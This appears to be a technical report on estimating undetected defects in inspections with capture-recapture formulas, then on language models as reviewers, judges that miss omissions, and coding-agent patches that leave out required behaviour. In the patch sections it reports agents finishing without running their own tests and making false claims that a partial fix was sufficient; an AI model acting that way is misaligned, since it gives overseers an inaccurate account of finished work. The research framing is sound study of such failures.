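If Ana finds 12 defects in the design of the shop's order system, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so an estimated 4 defects have been missed by both.

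| | Ben found | Ben missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana found | 6 | 6 |
| Ana missed | 4 | 4 (estimated) |

Small changes in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. With 5 shared defects instead of 6, the estimated number remaining rises from 4 to 7, and with 7 it falls to 2. Someone therefore has to decide carefully which reports describe the same defect. For example, Ana might write "no limit on the total refunded" and Ben "a double click refunds the order twice", although one check would fix both.

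False reports also distort the estimate. If Ana and Ben each add four that the other does not make, the estimate becomes 16 × 14 / 6, or about 37. At Lucent, only 13 percent of the issues reviewers raised before the meetings were defects that affected how the program worked, so a team must remove the other reports before using the formula.

### Estimators that relax the assumptions

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes that the inspectors work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. It also assumes that nobody adds or removes defects between the two readings, which is easy to ensure if both inspectors read the same version. The inspectors do not need to be equally skilled.

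Statisticians have developed other estimators for small samples and for defects that are not equally easy to find. In the table, *D* is the number of different defects on the pooled list, *k* is the number of inspectors, *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of defects that exactly one inspector found, and *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number that exactly two found. For Ana and Ben, these are 16, 2, 10 and 6.

| Estimator | Formula | Estimated total for Ana and Ben |
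|---|---|---|
| Lincoln-Petersen | *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m* | 20 |
| Chapman | (*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 | 19.4 |
| Jackknife (simplest version) | *D* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*k* − 1) / *k* | 21 |
| Chao | *D* + *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>) | 24.3 |

Chapman's formula corrects a bias in small samples and gives an estimate even if the lists share no defects. But it still assumes that the lists are independent and that all defects are equally easy to find. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* notes that the usual estimates of its uncertainty often perform poorly in small samples.

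The jackknife allows for some defects being harder to find than others. It starts from the number of defects that the pooled list would lose if one inspector were left out. If that number is large, another inspector would probably have added many more.

Chao's formula also allows for differences in difficulty. It relies on the defects that only one or two people found, because these are the most like the ones nobody found. It fails if no defect was found by exactly two people, and its estimate can be much too high when there are only two inspectors. In a simulation in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999), it typically overestimated the total by 32 percent when each inspector had a 45 percent chance of finding any given defect.

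### Why omissions make the estimate too low

Now suppose that the design has 30 defects. Twenty are visible on the page, and each inspector finds each of these with probability 0.6. The other ten are omissions, which each inspector finds with probability 0.1. On average, each inspector finds 12 visible defects and 1 omission, or 13 in all. They share 20 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.01 = 7.3 defects. The formula then gives

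13 × 13 / 7.3 ≈ 23.

The pooled list has 18.7 defects on average, so the team would expect about 4 to remain. About 11 actually remain, including 8 omissions and 3 visible defects. The estimate is roughly right for the visible defects alone.

This happens because the inspectors tend to find the same easy defects. The formula treats a large overlap as a sign that few defects remain, but here it is partly a sign that some defects are easy. For two equally skilled inspectors who work independently, the estimate is approximately

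*N* × (mean of *p*)<sup>2</sup> / (mean of *p*<sup>2</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of finding each defect. The mean of the squares is larger than the square of the mean whenever the chances differ, so unequal difficulty always pulls the estimate down.

More inspectors help, but slowly:

| Inspectors | Visible defects found, out of 20 | Omissions found, out of 10 | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
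| 1 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

About two-thirds of the new defects a fifth inspector finds are omissions, and the share rises with each additional inspector. With four inspectors, the jackknife estimates a total of about 27 defects and Chao's formula about 25, both short of 30.

The obvious remedy, estimating omissions separately, works with average counts but usually fails in a single inspection. Each inspector finds 1 omission on average and they share 0.1, so the formula gives 1 × 1 / 0.1 = 10. But in about nine inspections out of ten they will share none, and the formula will have no answer because it divides by zero. If each inspector had found one omission, Chapman's formula would then give 3 rather than 10.

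The size of the error depends on how much harder omissions are to find. In the Brazilian experiments, checklist readers found omissions about half as often as other defects. If that were the only difference in difficulty, the estimate would be about 8 percent too low. In Basili and Selby's programs, people found omissions about as often as other defects, so omissions as a class would have caused almost no error.

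No formula can count an omission that no inspector would ever find. If neither Ana nor Ben would think of a payment provider failing to answer, their lists will be the same whether or not the design covers that case. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) acknowledges this limit when applying a version of Chao's formula to reviews of scientific papers. Reviewers of a typical paper raised 27 different issues, and 81 percent of those issues were each raised by only one reviewer. The formula gave an estimated total of about 90, which includes only issues that similar reviewers would eventually raise. Some of the 90 may also be matters of opinion, which is another reason reviewers' lists can differ.

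### How the estimates compare with known totals

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, describe the early attempts. In 1972 Mills proposed seeding a program with defects and using the share of them that testers found to estimate how many real defects the testers had missed. If testers find half of the seeded defects and 8 real ones, the program probably has about 16 real ones in total. Critics replied that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low.

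Eick and colleagues first applied capture-recapture to inspections in the early 1990s, using it on software designs without seeding any defects. They did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors' impressions agreed with the estimates. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates account for omissions, because inspectors who have all overlooked the same omission will find a low estimate plausible.

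In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text known to contain 38. The estimates of the total were too low. They improved when the researchers separated the mistakes many people had found from those few had found, but this requires choosing a suitable cut-off from experience.

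Briand and colleagues used real inspection data from the NASA experiment on perspective-based reading. They took the defect lists that developers had made with their usual technique and, for each document, formed every possible group of two to six inspectors. They then compared each group's estimate with the known number of defects.

| Typical error in the estimated total | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
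|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled inspectors, equally easy defects | 36 percent too low | 28 percent too low |
| Lincoln-Petersen method | 45 percent too low | 34 percent too low |
| Jackknife | 52 percent too low | 28 percent too low |

Briand and colleagues wanted a typical error of no more than 20 percent in either direction, and no method met this standard reliably with fewer than four inspectors. The team recommended the jackknife for four or more experienced inspectors. Chao's formulas had smaller typical errors but sometimes gave extreme results; the highest estimate from three inspectors was 15 times the true total.

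A team might try to correct the bias by multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor. For the Lincoln-Petersen method with two inspectors, the factor would be about 1.8. Briand and colleagues tested this and found that it made the estimates much more variable. Estimates for some documents were still far too low, while those for others were now far too high.

The detection profile method, which Wohlin and Runeson proposed in 1998, avoids the assumption that all defects are equally hard to find. It sorts the defects by how many people found each one, fits a falling curve and extends it to estimate the total. The method goes wrong if every defect on the list was found by at least two people. In an example from Briand and colleagues, inspectors had found 13 of 15 defects, but the fitted curve implies a total of about 28.

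Some errors in the estimate matter less if the team only wants to know whether to inspect the document again. Suppose inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the team wants them to find at least 57 percent, the average for inspections of code and design documents in one literature review. If the team estimates that there are 24 defects, it will think the inspectors found 83 percent instead of 67, but the document should pass either way. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated such decisions for two inspectors, and Chapman's formula did best overall. It also did better than never inspecting again, which was the usual practice.

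Their simulation included two cases similar to the example with ten omissions, each with 20 easy defects and 10 hard ones. Chapman's formula typically gave estimates that were 27 percent too low in one case and 33 percent too low in the other. In the omission example, the inspectors have found 62 percent of the defects but appear to have found 81 percent. A team with a 70 percent threshold would therefore wrongly pass the document. If the threshold were 57 percent, the team would be right to pass it under that rule, even though the inspectors have found only 19 percent of the omissions.

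*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator. It also found that researchers had mostly tested the estimators and that reports of their use in practice were still needed.

### When inspectors look for different things

Different reading instructions can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose Ana reads as before, but Ben follows a procedure for finding omissions. His chance of finding an omission rises to 0.6, and his chance of finding a visible defect falls to 0.3. He now finds 12 defects on average and shares 4.2 with Ana, so the estimate is 13 × 12 / 4.2, or about 37, although the true total is still 30.

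| | Same instructions | Different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found together | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| Omissions found together, out of 10 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Estimated defects left | 4.4 | 16.3 |
| Actual defects left | 11.3 | 9.2 |

The pair finds more than three times as many omissions, but the estimate is now too high. Overestimating is usually less harmful than underestimating, since it leads to an unnecessary inspection instead of a false sense of security. If inspectors read different parts of the document, as some of the Osaka students did, the overlap is even less related to the number of remaining defects.

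None of the estimators that Briand and colleagues evaluated allows for inspectors who specialise. They left out Ebrahimi's 1997 estimator, which does, because the NASA inspectors in their data had not specialised. Perspective-based reading may affect the estimate less than expected, because readers at Lund University who used different perspectives found much the same defects.

### Language models as parallel reviewers

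Running a language model ten times on the same change costs much less than paying ten inspectors, but the runs all come from one model and probably miss many of the same defects. Suppose a change has 30 defects, and each run finds 15 of them with probability 0.9 and never finds the other 15. On average, two runs find 13.5 defects each and share 12.15, so the formula gives a total of 15. The pooled list has 14.85 defects, so the review looks almost complete although it has missed about half of the 30. More runs would make the team more confident in the total of 15 without correcting it.

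Using different models should help if they miss different defects. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs and recommends combining different models or settling disagreements by simulation, rather than running one model repeatedly. The models also often rejected correct designs. Such false reports could make an estimate of missed defects too high if they differ from model to model, and one that several models share could be mistaken for a confirmed defect.

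Models and people can differ in which flaws they find much more than two runs of a model do. *PRISM* (2026) describes a paper in which four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and a language model also found 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the flaws the people found concerned experimental design, while five of the model's concerned the paper's limitations and where its method applies. If the lists shared one flaw, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 196 flaws in total. That figure would mostly reflect how differently the people and the model read, so it would be a poor guide to how many flaws remain. But together they clearly found more flaws than either did alone. In software, *PROBE* (2026) similarly reports that leading coding agents find different bugs from those that maintainers fix.

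*PROBE* also gives a way to tell whether two reports describe the same defect. It first removes unlikely matches by comparing the descriptions, the code and the line numbers. It then uses a language model to check whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. This test would correctly match Ana's missing limit with Ben's double click. Line numbers are less useful for omissions, because two reviewers may report the same missing check at different lines.

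To measure how much two models' misses overlap, a team needs a set of known defects. Suppose each model misses 40 of 100 known omissions. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 16 of the same omissions, and the second model would find 24 that the first had missed. If both miss the same 35, the second model adds only 5. The known defects should be real where possible, because *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial defects had concealed bugs that the models missed.

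Agreement between models is a poor substitute for this measurement. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) warns that rating AI agents by how much they agree can reward a shared bias. It recommends having agents nominate items separately, judging everything on the combined list, and recording which agent found each item. It also advises reporting a range for the share of items found, and comparing the value of adding another agent with that of an audit before doing either. For the audit, the shop could have someone who has not seen the models' lists take a random sample of requirements and work out everything the code must do to meet them.

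## Tests of language models on incomplete requirements

Language models are good at finding missing text when they can compare it with the complete version. They are much less reliable when they have to work out for themselves what should be there. Published tests cover three tasks that people often confuse:

| Task | What the model receives | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Finding deletions | The complete text and a copy with parts removed | The refund request, and a copy without the words "or in part" |
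| Checking coverage | A higher-level document and a lower-level one based on it | The request and a design for refunds |
| Noticing a gap | One document | The request alone, which sets no limit on the total refunded |

A model can find deletions by matching lines between the original and the edited text. To check whether one document covers the content of another, it has to recognise the same content in different words. To notice a gap without a reference document, it has to know what should be there. A high score at finding deletions is therefore little evidence that a model would notice that a specification lacks a limit on refunds.

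### Finding deletions

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, removed about a tenth of the lines in poems, of the numbers in sequences, and of the changed lines in pull request diffs. They gave 14 models the original and the shortened version of each text and asked for exactly the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, and the average input is about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

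A model could find every missing line by copying out the whole original, so the researchers also counted false alarms. They combined recall (the detection rate) with precision, the share of reported lines that really were missing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 as a percentage. "Thinking" means that the model wrote out intermediate reasoning before it answered.

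| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a marker at each gap | 87.4 | 97.7 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in a 2026 rerun | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 |

Fu and colleagues suggested that the cause lies in the Transformer, the network design behind these models. A Transformer produces each word by giving weight, or "attention", to positions in the text it has received, and a deleted line has no position. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Average F1 across three models rose by about 42 percent, measured as a relative increase.

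The result fits the explanation but does not establish it, because markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are. A model can then look up the neighbouring lines in the original, which would help regardless of why the task was hard. The researchers also found that models were much better at spotting inserted lines, with an F1 of at least 86 on pull requests. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so they stood out in a diff.

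In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4 to test a format for reproducing experiments. Their results cast more doubt on the attention explanation, at least for pull requests. The model found 99.9 percent of the missing lines, but its precision was only 29 percent. It listed 13 lines per pull request when about 4 were missing. With a more general prompt it listed 26, and precision fell to 13 percent. The low F1 came almost entirely from false alarms, and an inability to attend to gaps would not explain those.

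The way researchers run the test also affects the score. In Benjelloun and colleagues' first attempt, F1 over all three kinds of text was 71. It rose to 96 after they split the work into batches, checked that every answer had come back in order, and reran the batches that failed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, so these scores describe models from 2025 and earlier. How well newer models detect plain deletions hardly matters in practice, because a coding agent can run a program to find them. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve every task in the benchmark.

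### Checking one document against another

No simple program can check whether a design covers everything in a request, because the two are worded differently. Requirements engineers use trace links, which connect each requirement to whatever implements it. A requirement without a link may have been left out of the design.

Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on finding trace links in an industrial case study. Performance on the evaluation's five tasks ranged from moderate to high. None of the tasks was detecting missing requirements, and a good score on finding links does not translate directly into a good score on detecting omissions. For example, a design might cover 90 of the shop's 100 requirements. If a model finds the links for 81 of those 90 and wrongly links 2 of the 10 that the design omits,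 it has found 90 percent of the real links, but only 8 of the 17 requirements it leaves unlinked are real omissions.

More direct measurements come from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctors' notes. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the scribes' errors. Developers often check the notes with a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues, who run a judge in production, tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They started with notes that matched the transcripts, then removed one fact from the note in 293 cases and added or altered one in 202.

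First, eight versions of a judge scored each flawed note and its correct counterpart. A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower half the time. Counting ties as half correct, the judges ranked 79 to 94 percent of the pairs correctly when the flawed note contained something wrong or invented, but only 50 to 63 percent when something was missing.

In practice, a judge sees only one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The next table shows how often different methods flagged a single note.

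| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score the note for accuracy and completeness, eight times | 8.3 percent | 6.5 percent |
| Answer yes or no on accuracy and completeness, eight times | 42.3 percent | 32.1 percent |
| List all the facts, flag the note unless it fully covers every one | 99.0 percent | 98.7 percent |
| List and grade the facts, flag the note if a critical one is absent | 24.6 percent | 2.7 percent |
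| The same, but also flag the note if a less important "supporting" fact is absent | 59.0 percent | 35.7 percent |
| List and check the facts within one long prompt | 36.9 percent | 6.2 percent |

Rewording the question did little to improve detection. The production judge's prompt had stated that omissions are not errors, and deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13 to 26 percent, but the judge still flagged 12 percent of the complete notes.

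The method with the fewest false alarms among the usable ones works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39.
2. It drops duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the others by importance.
3. It checks each fact against the note.
4. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The single long prompt combines much the same instructions into one request and costs about a tenth as much per note. It flags more omissions but returns only a score, while the step-by-step method identifies the missing fact. Of the omissions that the researchers graded as critical, the long prompt detected 59 percent and the step-by-step method detected 40 percent.

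The contrast with ordinary judges also depends on the settings. Fox and colleagues ran the ordinary judges without reasoning to keep costs realistic. When they put one of the same plain questions to a Gemini model, which cannot run without reasoning, it detected 19 to 21 percent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 1 to 4 percent of the complete notes, close to the step-by-step result. It was still much better at ranking notes with wrong or invented content than notes with omissions.

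People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. Basili and Selby's code readers also found omissions about as often as errors of commission. Neither study used the clinical notes, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

### Why presence checks help

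When a model judge is asked "Is anything missing?", it has to identify everything that should be there, look for each item, and combine the results into one answer. When it is asked "Where can staff enter the amount of a refund?", it only has to look for that item, and it can answer by pointing to a passage or failing to find one. Laitenberger and colleagues' procedure simplified the task for human readers in the same way, by having them mark off each class from the analysis.

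Fox and colleagues measured how much each part of the conversion contributes, on 131 notes with omissions:

| What the judge does | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Gives one score | 57 percent |
| Gives one score, with the list of facts in front of it | 63 percent |
| Gives one score after long reasoning | 67 percent |
| Gives one score after long reasoning, with the list | 70 percent |
| Gives a separate verdict on each fact | 79 percent |

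The list of requirements alone accounts for about a third of the gain from 57 to 79 percent, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. A team that includes the list in a prompt but asks only for an overall opinion would therefore miss much of the benefit.

Averaging the verdicts would also make omissions harder to detect. Complete notes covered 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. With false alarms held at 2.1 percent, a threshold on the average detected 7.6 percent of omissions. The rule about critical facts detected 20.6 percent from the same verdicts.

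A longer list brings more false alarms. If the model wrongly reports a present item as absent with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, a complete document with *n* listed items gets at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a checker wrongly flags each of 38 items 1 percent of the time, independently, it has a 32 percent chance of flagging at least one item in a complete document. Long lists also include items that a good document can leave out. The method that flagged nearly every complete note as incomplete had listed about 62 facts, many of them too minor for a doctor to record.

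An omission can go undetected even when the missing item is on the list, if the document mentions that item elsewhere. Fox and colleagues sometimes removed a fact from its proper place but left a restatement under another heading. The long prompt caught 4 of these 57 omissions, and the rule about critical facts caught none. In the shop example, a design might mention partial refunds in its overview but provide no field for the amount. Checking whether the design mentions partial refunds would miss this omission, so the check has to specify what a programmer needs, such as the field.

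### Items that nobody lists

The chance of catching an omission is the chance that the missing item is on the list, multiplied by the chance that the check then detects its absence, so a better check doesn't help if the item is not on the list.

This hardly affected the clinical study, because the transcript contained every fact the judge had to look for. When Fox and colleagues tested their method of listing facts on consultations they had written, it recovered 646 of 650 known facts. A list drawn from the shop's request would contain full and partial refunds, so it would expose the missing amount field. It would not contain the limit on the total or the silent provider, which have to come from another reference.

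An incomplete list can make a model worse at finding what the list leaves out. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The models could use the texts alone or also consult a record of replacements. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers deleted the relevant entry from the record.

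| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models apparently treated the absence of an entry as evidence that the citation was current. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma recovered most of the detections it had lost. But models also went back to raising false alarms about standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. If the same thing happens with requirements, a reviewer should run the presence checks and a separate open-ended reading, and leave the list out of the open-ended reading.

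### Noticing a gap with nothing to compare

An open-ended reading depends on the model's own idea of what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a test of this with vocabulary questions that each had a list of acceptable answers. The researchers added two wrong answers to some lists and removed two correct ones from others, then asked three Qwen2.5 models to repair the lists.

| Model | Wrong answers caught | Missing answers restored | False removals per correct list | False additions per correct list |
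|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71 percent | 10 percent | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 14B | 86 percent | 15 percent | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 72B | 86 percent | 38 percent | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The largest model restored the most missing answers, but it also proposed far more false additions. Assuming false additions were as common on incomplete lists as on correct ones, about 12 percent of its additions were right, compared with 15 percent for the smallest model. These models are old and fairly small. The researchers also tested a frontier model as the reviewer and showed it all the candidate answers. After they adjusted for false alarms, omissions were still harder to catch than wrong entries.

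The same trade-off appears with real software requests. Earlier researchers had used statistical models to predict terms that a requirement probably lacked. *Demystifying Feature Requests* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) objects that such predictions can misrepresent what the requester meant, and uses GPT-4o to list the missing information instead. The study used 100 feature requests for the Android apps of Mastodon, a social network, and Signal, a messaging service. Two people spent 15 to 20 minutes on each request and judged 57 incomplete. In one of these, a user wanted the app to group notifications but did not specify how many names to display or what should happen beyond that number.

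GPT-4o detected every incomplete request in a test set of 70, with a precision of 57 percent. About 40 of the requests were incomplete, which is also 57 percent, so the model must have flagged all 70. With six worked examples in the prompt, recall was 98 percent and precision 59 percent, which implies that it still flagged about nine out of ten complete requests.

The gaps the model named also matched the annotators' gaps poorly, with an average similarity between 0.14 and 0.27 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. This does not prove that the model was wrong, because someone can always ask for more detail about a feature, and nobody had a full list of what each request lacked. The two annotators did not always agree on which requests were incomplete, with kappa ranging from 0.40 to 0.87 across batches. A better test would be to ask the developers which of the model's questions they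 needed answered before they could write the code.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents ask for missing information before they start work. They took 500 reports of real problems in open-source projects, each detailed enough for a programmer to solve the problem, and had GPT-4o write shorter versions that left out much of the detail. Each agent received either the full or the short version and could ask a simulated user questions. In a neutral prompt, the researchers told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong prompt, they told it that asking questions was critical to success.

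| Model | Neutral: short reports with no question | Neutral: full reports with a needless question | Strong: short reports with no question | Strong: full reports with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent | 3 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 percent | 0 percent | 10 percent | 36 percent |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 percent | 0 percent | 66 percent | 6 percent |
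| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 percent | 30 percent | 94 percent | 4 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 percent | 46 percent | 6 percent | 93 percent |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent |

The strong prompt mostly made Llama ask more questions, whatever the report contained. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its successor suggests that the ability was improving.

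An agent that asks nothing may still have noticed the gap. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a model's reasoning recognises that information is missing and whether its answer then declines to guess. Vijayvargiya and colleagues recorded only whether the agent asked in its first three turns. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly from its own knowledge, which counts as a miss in the table but may not have harmed the result.

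All six models solved significantly more of the short reports when the prompt required them to ask questions than when they could not ask. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the short reports reached 89 percent of its rate on the full reports. It tended to explore the code first and then ask about what it could not find there. It averaged four questions per report, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder.

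The short reports are probably easier to recognise as incomplete than the shop's request. GPT-4o had removed code and error messages from them, so they looked vague throughout, whereas "support staff can refund a paid order, in full or in part" looks finished. The simulated user could also answer only from the full report. If that report itself omitted something, as the shop's request omits the limit on refunds, an agent that asked about it would have been told "I don't have that information", even if it had asked the right question.

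## What coding agents leave out of patches and what reviewers catch

Most of the defective patches in one large test of a coding agent lacked something the task required. Language models reviewing those patches missed most of the omissions when they saw only the diff. When they also had notes on possible problems, they rejected good patches almost as often as bad ones. Omissions seem less common in records of real pull requests, where reviewers seldom give incomplete work as the reason for rejecting an agent's change. But many of these pull requests have no recorded human review, and reviewers of the others could comment only on the omissions they noticed.

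### Omissions in tested patches

Guo and colleagues tested the model GPT-5.4 on 154 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problem reports in open-source projects. The agent could not see the benchmark's official tests. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others already pass and should keep passing. The researchers ran both kinds on each patch (the edits the agent submitted) and on 59 submissions from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

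| Result | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 53 | 15 |
| Omission | 76 | 33 |
| Regression (something that worked no longer does) | 9 | 1 |
| No change to the code | 16 | 10 |

GPT-5.4 made 154 submissions, of which 101 were defective, and 76 of those were omissions. Excluding submissions that changed nothing, omissions made up 89 percent of its defective patches.

The test results determined these labels, so a patch that attempted the required behaviour and got it wrong could count as an omission, because it would fail the same official test. A patch that left out something no official test covered would count as acceptable.

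The share of patches with omissions also depends on the tasks. GPT-5.4 submitted patches for 38 of 78 tasks in nine other programming languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 submitted patches for 23 of 120 Python tasks. All of these patches passed. The two agents changed nothing on the remaining tasks. Each agent had only twelve turns to read, edit and run code, so none of these figures is a general rate for coding agents.

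### A type check that accepts the number 1

One of the omissions was in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django's `isnull` condition selects records by whether a field is empty, and the task was to make it reject any value other than True or False. The agent added this check, where `self.rhs` is the value supplied:

```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
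```

Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the number 1 still gets through. Guo and colleagues call this an omission because the code does not reject such values. An inspector using Fagan's labels could equally classify the condition as wrong.

The agent had also written a test that supplied the number 1 and expected an error. That test would have exposed the defect, but the agent never managed to run it and finished anyway. Someone reading the diff would see a sensible check with a matching test, and would have to run the test or know this detail of Python to find the problem.

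Other studies suggest why agents stop too early. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that 127 of 188 failed runs contained at least one false claim that, if corrected, would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect. Many false claims about the fix were that a mechanism was sufficient when it covered only part of the required behaviour. In the shop example, an agent might see that its code returns money to the customer and conclude that refunds work. Finding the claim that matters is difficult because each failed run contained about 25 false claims, of which only about one led to a defect.

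In security work, an agent may protect one route through a program and leave another open. *SecProbe* (2026) points out that the agent's own tests can miss such an omission if a different check produces the expected refusal. Suppose a test requests two refunds for the same order and passes if the second is refused. It could pass because the payment provider refuses the request, even though the shop's own code doesn't limit refunds.

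Some studies of agent failures group omissions with other defects. *Pairing Matters* (2026) classified 1,100 unsuccessful runs and put 33 percent of them in one category, "wrong or incomplete fix".

### What model reviewers caught

Guo and colleagues then tested whether six language models, all older or smaller than GPT-5.4, could tell the defective patches from the good ones. Each model could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", and the researchers took the majority of five votes.

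The initial sample was 32 submissions for Django, nine of which had omissions. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted all nine when given only the problem report and the patch. GPT-4.1 caught 27 percent, probably 3 of the 11 defective submissions, since no whole number out of nine gives that figure. With only this information, reviewers rejected almost no good patches because they accepted nearly everything.

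Reviewers did not do much better when shown the full trace, a record of everything the agent did. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught 17 percent of the omissions with it. The trace contains many plausible steps and confident statements, and the reviewer still has to work out what is missing.

The researchers next organised the evidence into notes that matched the changed code with the requirements and listed possible problems, which nobody had verified. With these notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 91 percent of the defective Django submissions, but also 86 percent of the good ones. For the other 122 submissions, the next table compares the notes with a version that included the official test results.

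| Reviewer | Notes: defective rejected | Notes: good rejected | Official results: defective rejected | Official results: good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 percent | 75 percent | 98 percent | 0 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69 percent | 66 percent | 96 percent | 9 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43 percent | 44 percent | 91 percent | 47 percent |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51 percent | 41 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent |
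| Qwen3 235B | 28 percent | 19 percent | 90 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 percent | 62 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent |

With unchecked notes, no reviewer's rejection rate was more than 10 percentage points higher for defective patches than for good ones. The notes mostly made the models more likely to reject patches in general. The notes on the Django patch included a warning that the check might behave surprisingly with 0 and 1, and Llama correctly rejected the patch. But notes on good patches also included warnings, such as that a patch had changed a test file.

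The near-perfect scores with official results are less impressive than they look, because the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective. The reviewers only had to read the results correctly, and some did not. Qwen 2.5 72B often rejected good patches for supposedly failing the tests, while quoting a line that showed a pass. Guo and colleagues present these scores as an upper limit, since a project that already had a complete set of official tests would have little need for the reviewer.

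A correct hint about what was missing also helped reviewers. The researchers took correct patches and deleted one branch from each, leaving code that still ran. They then gave reviewers the notes with or without a line naming the missing item.

| Reviewer | Caught with notes alone, of 15 omissions | Caught with the missing item named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53 percent | 100 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40 percent | 100 percent |
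| GPT-4 Turbo | 13 percent | 100 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 percent | 100 percent |

An empty section in the same format did not produce this gain, so the gain came from the named item. As with the presence checks on clinical notes, the reviewers could use a correct item once they had it. This experiment does not show whether a model could have found the item or, because it included no false hints, whether the reviewers would have rejected them.

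### Generated tests in place of official ones

Guo and colleagues also built a review process that needs no official tests. It is a cascade, in which cheap checks come first and the reviewer sees only what they leave undecided:

1. Reject a submission that changes no code.
2. Reject a patch if static analysis finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the problem report and the patch. Keep the test only if it fails on the original code because the required behaviour is missing.
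4. Run the test on the patched code. Reject the patch if the test fails and accept it if the test passes.
5. If there is no usable test, have Llama 3.1 8B review the patch, with the option of answering "uncertain".

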